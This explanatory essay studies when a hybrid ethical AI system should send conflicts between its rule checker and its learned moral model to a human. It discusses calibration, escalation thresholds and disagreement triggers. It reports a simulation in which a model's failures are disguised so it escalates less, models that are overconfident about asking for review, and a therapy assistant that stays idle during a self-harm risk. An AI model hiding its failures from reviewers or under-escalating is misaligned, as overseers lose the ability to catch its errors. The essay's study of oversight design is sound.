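# When a conflict between a rule checker and a learned moral model should go to a human

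## Rule checkers, learned models and how they come to disagree

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. Engineers have two main methods. They can write moral rules for a program to apply, or they can collect people's judgments on many cases and train a statistical model to predict what people would say about a new one. Some systems use both methods to evaluate each proposed action. The results usually match. When they differ, the system must still do something, so its designer has to decide in advance which disagreements a person should review.

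Designers could send a person the cases where the learned model gives its own verdict a low probability, where the two verdicts are far apart, or where a mistake would do the most harm. They could also send hardly any. Each policy leaves some mistakes uncaught and uses some human attention. Direct evidence on which works best is scarce. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines and classed a little under a quarter as hybrids of rules and learning. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one, and the field had no shared benchmarks. Most measurements of when a machine should call in a person come instead from image recognition, driving, content moderation and coding agents, and applying them to moral decisions requires some caution.

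### Two ways of judging an action

A rule checker is the part of a system that applies explicit rules to a case and returns a verdict r, which is 1 for permitted and 0 for forbidden. Anyone can read the rules, dispute them and ask for a change. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017), a position paper by philosophers and engineers, recommends such methods for limited domains whose situations the designers can foresee, since engineers can then verify the system before anyone uses it. But ethical guidelines are abstract. To implement a term like "harm" or "consent", a programmer must choose one interpretation, while people adjust the meaning to the context. The programmer must also encode any common sense that a rule relies on.

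A learned model returns a probability p that an action is acceptable. It approves the action when p is above 0.5 and condemns it when p is below. The best-known moral model is Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations and described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Delphi judges that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong, although nobody wrote a rule about bears. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts on unseen cases matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose language model.

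That figure measures agreement with the people who labelled the data, who were mostly educated, white and American. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, argues that the model can only approximate the judgments of the population that produced its training data. Charisi and colleagues worry that a learned component is a black box that solves the problem most of the time, but that engineers cannot rely on in a new case or explain afterwards. They also doubt that learning avoids moral theory, since deciding which features of a case go into the data is already part of choosing a theory.

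Rule checkers and learned models are each strong roughly where the other is weak, which is the main argument for combining them. Jiang and colleagues take their version of this argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics has to "work from both ends", with principles correcting popular prejudice and considered judgments correcting the principles. They also built a hybrid version of Delphi along these lines.

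Some advocates of hybrids would not have the learned part make moral judgments. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that facts about what people do or approve of don't imply what anyone ought to do. In their scheme, ethical theory provides a test, and machine learning is used only to find out whether an action passes it. Their example is an ambulance that uses its siren whenever this would shorten the trip. The test is whether sirens would still speed up ambulances if every ambulance used them on every trip, which is determined from data on how drivers react. The two parts never give conflicting verdicts because they answer different questions. Charisi and colleagues instead suggest using a programmed policy for decisions that could lead to a death and learned preferences for decisions about a user's autonomy.

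Conflicts arise only where a designer has the rule checker and the learned model judge the same action. This provides a second opinion on every case. If Kim and colleagues are right, the learned model's judgment has no moral authority of its own, though it may still be a useful sign that the rule has missed something.

### GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way to surround a learned agent with explicit rules. The design splits the agent into three modules. The Moral Module uses explicit logic to work out which kinds of action are permissible in a situation, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk". The Decision-Making Module, which can contain a large language model or almost any other agent, picks the concrete step that best serves the task within those limits. The Guard blocks that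 step if it fits none of the permitted kinds of action. A Moral Advisor, a person or committee outside the system, monitors its behaviour and sends back corrections with reasons.

The paper's worked example is an imaginary therapy assistant with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's expressed wishes, with wishes ranked above privacy. A depressed patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The Moral Module classes the patient's location as private, which triggers only the privacy rule. Calling for help would disclose the location, so the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects afterwards that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module then adds a reporting rule and ranks it above privacy, because the privacy rule was the one triggered in the criticised case.

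The patient then sends the message again and pleads with the system not to intervene. The reporting rule now requires a call, the rule about the patient's wishes forbids it, and the two rules are not ranked. The Moral Module returns both options as permissible, and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them, perhaps by estimating how real the danger is. If it proposes a call, the Guard can still reject it, for example because the number does not belong to an emergency service.

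GRACE's Moral Module is a rule checker, but its learned part proposes actions and need not judge them morally, so most disagreements would appear as blocked proposals rather than as two conflicting verdicts. A human, the Moral Advisor, corrects the assistant after the event. The published design has no trigger, meaning a test that decides whether a case goes to a human reviewer before the system acts. Jahn and colleagues mention in a footnote that a more advanced version might let the Advisor resolve disputes between modules. They have two proof-of-concept implementations and leave the full evaluation for later, so they report no figures on how often GRACE's parts would conflict.

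### The address request

Suppose a housing charity runs a software assistant that answers enquiries about its clients. A caller asks for a client's address and says the client is in danger. The charity's rule forbids disclosing an address without the client's consent. The rule checker finds no consent on file and returns "forbidden". The learned model gives a high probability that telling the caller is acceptable, because people tend to approve of sharing information that could keep someone from harm.

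A conflict is a case in which the rule checker and the learned model give opposite verdicts. Each has two possible verdicts, so two of the four combinations are conflicts.

| | Model approves (p above 0.5) | Model condemns (p below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule permits (r = 1)** | Agreement: the action goes ahead | Conflict: no rule stands in the way, but the model predicts that people would object |
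| **Rule forbids (r = 0)** | Conflict: the address request | Agreement: the system blocks the action |

The default outcome is what the system does in a conflict if no human reviews it. The system follows either the rule or the model. At the charity it follows the rule, so the caller does not get the address.

Letting the rule win is not necessarily safe. In the address request it means refusing, and a refusal can also do harm. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that deciding not to act has a moral side too, in response to researchers who would keep machines from acting wherever people disagree about ethics. The idle therapy assistant is a fair example. When the rule permits an action but the model rates it as wrong, letting the rule win means going ahead with something that, by the model's estimate, most people would find wrong.

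### Why the verdicts part

Some rules are too broad and cover cases they weren't meant for. A charity's rule against giving out addresses is written to stop violent ex-partners and debt collectors, but it also stops a paramedic who needs a flat number. Traffic law has the same problem when a driver runs a red light in an emergency. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* lists this among the cases in which people might overlook a breach of the law.

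In other cases, no rule covers the situation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a thesis that developed an earlier prototype of the ideas in GRACE, describes a delivery robot that has to cross a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the river. If the robot has no rule that makes a drowning person a reason for a rescue, it keeps delivering its package until a human judge corrects it. A checker that can only answer "permitted" or "forbidden" usually answers "permitted" when no rule applies, because nothing forbids the action. If the charity's rule covers only addresses and a caller asks which bus the client takes home, the checker lets the answer through, while a reasonable learned model would classify it as wrong.

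The difference between a rule that is too broad and a rule that is missing is partly a matter of description. The therapy assistant lacked a rule about reporting self-harm, but one could equally say that its privacy rule had too few exceptions. Adding a higher-ranked rule about reporting has the same effect as adding an exception to the privacy rule.

The rule checker and the learned model also depend on a description of the case, which may be wrong. Kim and colleagues note that even "Thou shalt not kill" applies to an action only once somebody knows the relevant facts. Their example is a car joining a busy road. In some countries drivers push in without waiting for a gap, and the others expect it and make room, but elsewhere the same move causes accidents. A self-driving car with a sound principle and the wrong data about local habits will get this wrong. At the charity, the model's approval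 depends on a claim by a stranger on the telephone, who may be the person the client is hiding from. The rule checker can also have wrong information, for example if the client consented last week on a paper form that nobody entered into the database. In cases like these, each part may be right about the case as described to it.

Sometimes the model is wrong. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged spending $15 on one's children's Christmas presents reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million still okay, and $15 billion wasteful. According to Discover, Delphi's developers admit that it has trouble with unlawful acts, and their example is that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. A rule against running red lights is right about the hurried driver but too broad for an emergency. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gave driving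 dilemmas to several general language models and found that their preferences differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, and varied with the language of the question. Those models are now old and were not trained specifically as moral judges. Still, a charity that takes calls in several languages would want to know whether the same request produces a conflict in one language but not in another.

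The rule checker and the learned model can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. Suppose the client once told the charity never to reveal the address to anyone, whatever the reason, and now seems to be in danger. The client's wishes and the client's safety both matter, but they conflict, as they do for the therapy patient who asks for no intervention. Jiang and colleagues give the milder example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people one loves. Better rules and more training data will not remove such conflicts, and two careful reviewers may well decide them differently.

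The verdicts alone are not enough to identify which of these causes produced a conflict. An overbroad rule and a mistaken model can both produce r = 0 and p = 0.9, but the charity should tell the caller if the rule is overbroad and refuse if the model is mistaken. A trigger that uses only r and p can at best pick out the conflicts in which the default outcome is more likely to be wrong.

### One day of decisions

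No moral hybrid has been published with all the numbers needed to compare triggers, so the figures below are invented for illustration. The charity's system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 400 are conflicts. The table sorts the conflicts by margin, the distance |p − r| between the model's probability and the rule's verdict. The margin is 0.85 when p is 0.85 and the rule prohibits the act (r = 0), or when p is 0.15 and the rule permits it (r = 1). The lowest band starts at 0.5 because p and r lie on opposite sides of 0.5 in a conflict.

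| Group of cases | Number per day | Review would overturn | Overturn rate q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, margin 0.5–0.7 | 240 | 15 | 6% |
| Conflicts, margin 0.7–0.9 | 110 | 20 | 18% |
| Conflicts, margin above 0.9 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All conflicts | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Agreements | 9,600 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All decisions | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The overturn rate q is the share of cases in a group where careful review would reverse the system's default action. The 40 bad agreements are shared errors, where the rule checker and the learned model agree but are both wrong.

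The count of 60 errors among the conflicts depends on the charity's choice of default. The two verdicts in a conflict are opposites, so a system that always sided with the model would be right in those 60 cases and wrong in the other 340. The count also treats careful review as the standard of correctness. Tolmeijer and colleagues find fault with each candidate for such a standard: widely shared opinions can be wrong, experts in ethics disagree among themselves, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions. A real charity's count would therefore be somewhat uncertain.

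A missed conflict is one that the system did not escalate, although careful review would have reversed the default outcome. If the charity reviews nothing, it has 60 missed conflicts a day. Review volume is the number of cases sent to humans in a given period, here a day. Precision is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer overturns the default. Recall is the share of all errors, including shared ones, that the reviews catch. Here the total is 100 errors.

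Suppose the charity reviews all 400 conflicts and reviewers correct 60 errors. Precision is 60 out of 400, or 15%, so in the other 340 cases the reviewer only confirms what the system would have done anyway. Recall is 60 out of 100. No trigger that uses only conflicts can have higher recall, because the rule checker and the model share the other 40 errors, and those cases produce no conflict.

Disagreement is already a useful filter. If the charity instead reviewed 400 of its 10,000 decisions at random, it could expect to find 4 errors. But if it can review only 100 conflicts a day, it has to choose among them. Choosing at random would find about 15 errors and miss about 45 others. A trigger is worth having only if it finds more than 15 errors in 100 reviews.

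## Escalating when the model's confidence is low

The oldest proposal for improving on a random choice of cases is to send people those in which the learned model has low confidence. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its verdict, so it equals p when the verdict is approval and 1 − p when it is condemnation. With only two possible verdicts, it never falls below 50%.

This trigger relies on the model being calibrated, which means that when it gives 70% confidence to a group of cases, about 70% of those verdicts are right. Suppose a calibrated model gives 99% confidence to 9,000 cases and 70% to another 1,000. It will make about 90 errors in the large group and 300 in the small one. People who reviewed only the small group would catch about 300 of the 390 errors with a tenth of the work of reviewing every case, and nobody would have to list difficult topics beforehand.

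### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the system acts on the model's verdict unless a person steps in. Acting costs nothing when the verdict is right and causes a loss L when it is wrong. If the model is calibrated and its confidence is s, the verdict is wrong with probability 1 − s, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − s) × L. A review costs C and, for now, always gives the right answer. It is worth its price when

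C < (1 − s) × L, which is the same as s < 1 − C/L.

If the loss from an error (L) is four times the cost of a review (C), C/L is 0.25 and the system should escalate every case with confidence below 75%. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold rises to 95%. If the loss is less than twice the cost, the threshold drops below 50%. Confidence is never that low, so no review is worth doing. These thresholds assume L is known, although moral harm is hard to quantify.

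Researchers call this Chow's rule, usually citing Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, trace the rule to a 1957 paper by Chow. The 1970 paper added a general relation between errors and rejected cases, which a designer can use to calculate the error rate. For example, raising the threshold from 75% to 76% escalates a few more cases, about a quarter of which would have been errors. If the probabilities are right, adding up such steps gives the expected number of errors at any threshold before anyone reviews a case.

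The model's probability estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the escalation rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Some organisations can't say what a review costs but know how many they can do. Shekhar and colleagues show that the best policy for them is to escalate the cases whose probability is closest to 50%, up to the permitted share. A charity with time for 100 reviews would review the 100 cases with the lowest confidence. A designer can also fix the error rate among the cases the system handles alone and review as few of the others as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits this version to Pietraszek.

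Reviewers make mistakes too, so *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) replaces the 1 in the formula with the probability that the reviewer is right. The preprint is mostly theoretical and is about small language models that hand work to larger ones. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and an error costs as much as four reviews, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%, because some reviews fail to prevent the error.

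### What a wrong probability costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that 1 − C/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for a calibrated model, and that systematic bias in either direction raises that cost. An overconfident model that adds 10 points to every probability effectively lowers a 75% threshold to 65%, so cases with a true probability between 65% and 75% never reach a reviewer and more conflicts are missed. An underconfident model that subtracts 10 points effectively raises the threshold to 85%, so people review more cases, including ones that weren't worth checking.

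The most harmful errors are those the model makes with confidence. Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks and disguised some of the small model's failures by giving them the same signals as its successes. Final accuracy was 95.2% with no failures disguised and 85.7% with 30% disguised. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager who watched only the review queue would have seen a lighter workload.

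Good calibration isn't sufficient either. If the charity's model were right in 96% of decisions and gave each one 96% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would be useless for choosing which decisions to review. Shaikh therefore treats a large calibration error as a warning but doesn't assume a small one guarantees safety.

Guard models, which are language models that classify messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe, are fairly similar to a learned moral model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 sets of examples. They measured expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Every model had an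 average error above 10%, which they consider poor. Several models assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts.

Calibration error also varied widely between kinds of case, which the averages don't show. Llama-Guard's was 9% on one set of user messages and 68% on another set of harmful requests. When users tried to trick the models, WildGuard still classified messages very well (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%), but its calibration error was 34.9%. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

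Repairs helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a constant, which makes extreme probabilities less extreme. It reduced Llama-Guard's average error on user messages from 28.5% to 26.3%. It doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so a charity that always reviews the 100 least confident cases would still review the same 100. Another repair measures the model's bias on an empty input and corrects for it. This helped most of the models on user messages, but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%.

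### Calibration on conflicts

Chow's rule requires the probability that the default outcome is right, which poses a problem for a hybrid system but not for a single model. When the rule checker's verdict is the default, as at the charity, the model's confidence in a conflict is its estimate of the probability that the default outcome is *wrong*. If the model were calibrated on conflicts, the rule would be wrong in 55% of the conflicts where the model's confidence was 55%, and the charity would do better to follow the model in those cases.

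A model's calibration over all cases doesn't carry over to its conflicts with a rule checker, because a conflict is itself evidence against the model. Take 1,000 cases in which a calibrated model has 90% confidence, and suppose the rule checker is right 95% of the time and the errors of the two are unrelated. In 45 cases only the model is right, and in 95 only the rule checker is. People who review conflicts see only these 140 cases, and the model is right in just 32% of them.

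The charity's invented figures have the same pattern. In a conflict the margin equals the model's confidence, so the lowest band holds 240 conflicts with confidence between 50% and 70%, or about 60% on average. Reviewers would side with the model in 15 of them, or 6%. Suppose the model and the rule checker agree on another 326 decisions in the same confidence band, and the model is right in 325 of those. The model is then right in 340 of all 566 decisions, or 60%, so an audit of all decisions would show that this band is well calibrated.

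Suppose the charity nevertheless applies the 75% threshold to its conflicts and treats one error as equivalent to four reviews. If the conflicts are spread evenly within each band, it will carry out about 270 reviews and find about 20 errors, whereas reviewing 270 conflicts at random would find about 40. The 40 errors it misses under the threshold count as 160 reviews, so the day's total is equivalent to 430 reviews, compared with 240 if it reviews nothing.

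Chow's reasoning still applies if the charity uses the right probability, which is the overturn rate q for a group of conflicts. With the rule as default, a review is worthwhile when q is above C/L, here 25%. To estimate q, the charity needs a record of conflicts that people have already reviewed. It should use that record, rather than the model's confidence, to decide whether weak or strong objections go to a person first.

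*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class of image. A hybrid system could likewise use one threshold when the rule forbids an act that the model rates acceptable, and another when the rule permits an act that the model rates wrong.

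### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Designers can avoid trusting the model's probabilities by choosing the threshold on cases that people have already judged. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that predict which of two texts people will prefer. The designer picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people. Using 500 labelled comparisons, the method starts with a threshold of nearly 100% and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates the highest rate of disagreement that is plausible given the labelled cases, and stops before that rate exceeds 10%. The final threshold meets the target with a probability that the designer also chooses, here 90%.

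Jung and colleagues compared this with trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 90%, as a designer would if the model were perfectly calibrated. On summaries of online posts, that shortcut reached 90% agreement in only 42% of 1,000 runs with different random splits of the data. The labelled threshold reached it in 90.8% of runs. But it gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the comparisons, even though it passed doubtful cases from cheap models to stronger ones, while the shortcut gave a verdict on 89.6%. No person reviewed anything in this experiment, but in a moral system the 44% of comparisons without a verdict would go to people.

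Part of the improvement came from a better measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues prompted the model several times, each time with sample judgments from a different person, and averaged the answers. On the summaries, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 19.6% to 3.9%. The technique seems well suited to moral judgments because people often differ on them, but nobody has tried it on a moral hybrid.

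The guarantee holds only for cases drawn from the same source as the labelled ones. If the charity labelled 500 of its decisions at random, about 20 would be conflicts, and reviewers would overturn about three of those. A guarantee based on that sample would therefore give very little assurance about conflicts. The charity could label 500 conflicts instead. That many arise in little more than a day, but labelling them would take five days at 100 reviews a day.

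### Letting the model decide whether to escalate

Many AI agents are language models that give no usable probability, and designers often let the agent decide when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well this works with eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. Their four main tasks came from records of human behaviour: whether a guest cancels a hotel booking, whether a lender approves a loan, whether readers call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer prefers. They separately report a fifth task made of moral dilemmas about driving.

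Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a sentence about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, then gave one sentence of reasoning and a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and had to either implement it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy stated in the sentence and measured how often each model escalated at each level. They then calculated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

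The implicit thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were always right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano could see its review volume jump without changing anything else.

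Next they removed the sentence about accuracy and compared the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate with its real accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a real one of 78%, but its implied accuracy was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. These results show on real models the same problem as calibration on conflicts, that an average over all cases can hide opposite errors in different groups.

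They also tried to correct two models' behaviour through prompts. They told each model that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, let it reason longer before answering, or did both. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the option with the lower expected loss, using the 75% threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
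| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model made better predictions but also escalated less. Stating the costs helped GPT-5-mini even with minimal reasoning. Both models did best with more reasoning and stated costs together.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did much better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the sentence, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including all those on film preferences, a task it had not seen in training.

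That result depended on the sentence about accuracy. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong number. On the two tasks tested this way, its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error was weighted four times as heavily as a review. The training had taught the model how to use a reliable probability, but the model still could not produce one.

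If a designer can read p directly, ordinary code can compare it with a threshold, so the model doesn't need to make this decision. This removes the erratic implicit thresholds but not the overconfidence. If the charity has to rely on an agent's own choice, it could supply the missing sentence from its records, such as "Reviewers overturned 18% of conflicts like this one."

### Training a second model to predict errors

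Another approach is to treat the model's confidence as one signal among several. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's moderation verdict is correct. Its inputs include the probabilities of the possible answers and the confidence the language model states in words. The predictor also uses the language model's reports that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy doesn't settle the case.

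Bachar and colleagues tested the method on 1,680 English texts and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. With GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the best simple confidence measure escalated 331 of roughly 900 verdicts, while the learned predictor escalated 148. They put the expected cost at $132 for the simple measure and $38 for the predictor, a saving of 71%. On the videos, the predictor cut the same model's expected cost from $37 to $22, but it saved at most $1 for four of the nine language models.

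The study's dollar figures overstate the benefit of escalating because its cost formula credits each caught error twice, once by not counting it as missed and again by subtracting the price of an error. If we charge only for each review and each missed error, the reported results imply a cost of roughly $120 to $130 for the predictor and more than $200 for the simple measure. Trusting GPT-4o-mini on every text would have cost $127. The predictor chose cases better than the simple measure, catching nearly as many errors (about 100) with less than half the reviews, but it cost about the same as no review at all.

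In the study, a human review counts as about 64% as bad as an error. By Chow's rule, a review is then worthwhile only when the model's verdict has less than a 36% chance of being right. Bachar and colleagues tuned their threshold with a formula that favors review more and ended up near 50%, so people review many cases where the benefit doesn't justify the effort.

Leaving out any of the three kinds of input raised the cost, and for most models on the texts, leaving out the answer probabilities raised it most. The two "inconclusive" answers also help decide what should happen after escalation. Bachar and colleagues would send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and use policy gaps to revise the guidelines. At the charity, a caller whose identity nobody can confirm is a case of missing evidence, and the question about the client's bus is a gap in the rules. Asking the language model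 to reason step by step inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration, so Bachar and colleagues left those results out.

Such a predictor would help a moral hybrid mainly because it can estimate that a verdict has less than a 50% chance of being right, which the model's own confidence never does. If the charity added the rule checker's verdict to the inputs and trained the predictor on reviewed cases, it could learn that the model is usually wrong when the two disagree. Bachar and colleagues had no rule checker, so their results can't show how much this would help. They trained on about 3,500 labelled verdicts for the texts. Collecting that many would take the charity 35 days at 100 reviews a day.

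## Escalating when the two verdicts are far apart

Most of the triggers above use a model's estimate of its own reliability, such as a probability or a request for help. A designer can instead compare the two verdicts, because anyone who can read both outputs can see a conflict.

Disagreement is attractive as a trigger because it can catch confident errors, which a confidence threshold lets through. If the model gives 99% to a wrong verdict and the rule checker gives the right one, the conflict still shows up. The method also works with closed products. If the charity bought its rule checker and its model from different companies, and neither company explained how its product works, staff could still log the two verdicts and compare them. They would need no labelled cases to begin.

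A conflict doesn't show which part is wrong, though, and none appears when both parts make the same mistake.

### Arguing Machines

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of this approach in *Arguing Machines*, using images and driving rather than moral judgments. They treated a primary system as a black box and added a second system that had learned the same task separately. A small program compared the two outputs and called a person when they differed by more than a set amount.

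Their first test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The primary system was the neural network ResNet-50, and the second was another network, VGG-16. The two gave different labels to 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the test set. Fridman and colleagues assumed that a person would always label a disputed image correctly.

| Method | Images with the wrong label |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% |
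| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% |
| Both networks' predictions combined, no person | 24.4% |
| Person reviews 23.3% of images at random | 19.3% |
| Person reviews the disputed 23.3% | 10.7% |

Combining the networks without a person hardly helped. Reviewing the disputed images removed more than twice as many errors as reviewing the same number at random. ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of the images that reached a person (precision), and these included 57.6% of its errors (recall). The remaining errors were images to which both networks gave the same wrong label.

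The reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to improve on ResNet-50, which was right on only 38% of the disputed images. Almost any attentive person would do better, and if the reviewer mislabelled one disputed image in ten, the final error would be about 13%. The charity's default outcome, however, is already right in 85% of conflicts. If reviewers handled all 400 and were right less than 85% of the time, they would add more errors than they removed.

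Precision also depends on what counts as an error. Fridman and colleagues scored the same disputes again, counting a network as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses. Precision fell to 22.2%, because the networks could differ on their first choice and both be right.

### How often an alarm is real

The second test used 420 hours of driving by 16 Tesla cars with the first version of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the steering angle from video and compared its angle with Autopilot's. They capped both angles at 10 degrees to either side, scaled them to run from −1 to 1, and added up the differences over the 30 video frames in a second. The best threshold was a total of 10, or an average difference of about 3.3 degrees per frame.

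The recordings contained 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control. The researchers counted the five seconds before each one and the second after it as a disengagement period. They drew equal numbers of test windows from these periods and from the rest of the driving. On those windows the threshold had a mean error rate of 9.6%, which the paper reports as 90.4% accuracy. The abstract presents the same figure as the share of difficult disengagements that the method predicted, which is a different quantity.

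On a real road, windows near a disengagement are much rarer than other windows. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. It assumes that the trigger misses 9.6% of the windows near a disengagement and gives a false alarm in 9.6% of the others, although the paper reports only the average of the two rates.

| | Seconds of driving | Seconds with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Near a disengagement | 39,000 | about 35,300 |
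| All other driving | 1,473,000 | about 141,400 |
| Total | 1,512,000 | about 176,700 |

Roughly one alarm in five would be real. The alarm would be on 12% of the time. A monitor that never gave an alarm would be right 97.4% of the time, because only 2.6% of the driving falls near a disengagement.

Disagreement is still informative here, since a window with an alarm is nearly eight times as likely as an average one to be close to a disengagement. Many of the false alarms would also come in runs of several seconds, so the driver would notice fewer separate warnings than the number in the table. But the 90.4% doesn't measure the workload. A designer who tests a trigger on equal numbers of good and bad cases has to recalculate with the real proportions before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

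### What the margin adds

The ImageNet test used only whether two labels differed, while the driving test used the size of the difference. In a moral hybrid, the margin |p − r| is meant to measure that size.

Two steering angles can differ by a little or a lot because each is a number on a scale. A rule checker's verdict has no scale or confidence attached, so the checker returns the same 0 for a debt collector as for a paramedic. When the checker and the model conflict, the margin between their verdicts is therefore the model's confidence.

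This weakens the argument for looking from outside. Anyone can see that the verdicts conflict without trusting the model's probabilities, but sorting conflicts by margin requires trusting them. If the charity's model were like the guard models that give more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts, most conflicts would land in the top band, and the margin would do little to separate them.

This also means that the low-confidence and wide-gap triggers rank conflicts by the same number in opposite directions. The low-confidence trigger sends the 55% cases to a person first, while the wide-gap trigger starts with the 95% cases.

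The margin also applies to agreements, where it equals 1 minus the model's confidence and so runs from 0, when the model is certain, to 0.5, when it is undecided. A threshold of 0.3 would catch every conflict plus the agreements in which the model's confidence is below 70%. On the charity's figures, escalating those agreements isn't worthwhile, because there are 326 of them a day and the shared verdict is wrong in one.

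### Giving the rule a score

One remedy is to score how likely the facts are to match the rule. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a filter for chatbots. A language model estimates the probability that each relevant fact is true, for example that a request is harmful or that the chatbot has refused it. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, then calculates the probability that each rule applies.

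Suppose the charity's rule allows disclosure if the client has consented or the caller works for an emergency service. For the first caller, the language model estimates a 2% chance of consent and a 40% chance that the caller is a paramedic. If the two facts are independent, the rule permits disclosure with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.60, or 41%. For a second caller, the chance of consent is the same but the chance of a paramedic is 1%, so the rule permits disclosure with probability 3%. A checker that rounds every fact to true or false returns "forbidden" for both, so if the learned model's p is 0.9, both have a margin of 0.9. With the graded rule, the margins are 0.49 and 0.87. For the first caller, staff should ring the ambulance station and check. For the second, they face the harder question of whether the rule needs an exception.

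Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Another language model scored the replies.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy written into the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard answered 11 fewer harmful requests and refused 23 more harmless ones. Making the rules more detailed, from 4 facts to 16, reduced both kinds of error, but going to 24 changed neither. No person reviewed any cases, so the test shows that graded rules can work as a filter but not that they choose good cases for review. The probabilities of the facts also came from the same language model that wrote the replies, so a graded rule checker of this kind has the calibration problem that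 the rule checker was supposed to avoid.

Amazon sells a simpler version, called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates text into formal logic and tests it against a policy. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the customer sets a confidence threshold for the translation, and the software marks a case below it as ambiguous instead of valid or invalid. A designer could send ambiguous cases straight to a person. Translation accuracy depends most on how the variables are described, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. If the charity described a variable only as "client has agreed", the software might match it to a client's agreement to receive a newsletter.

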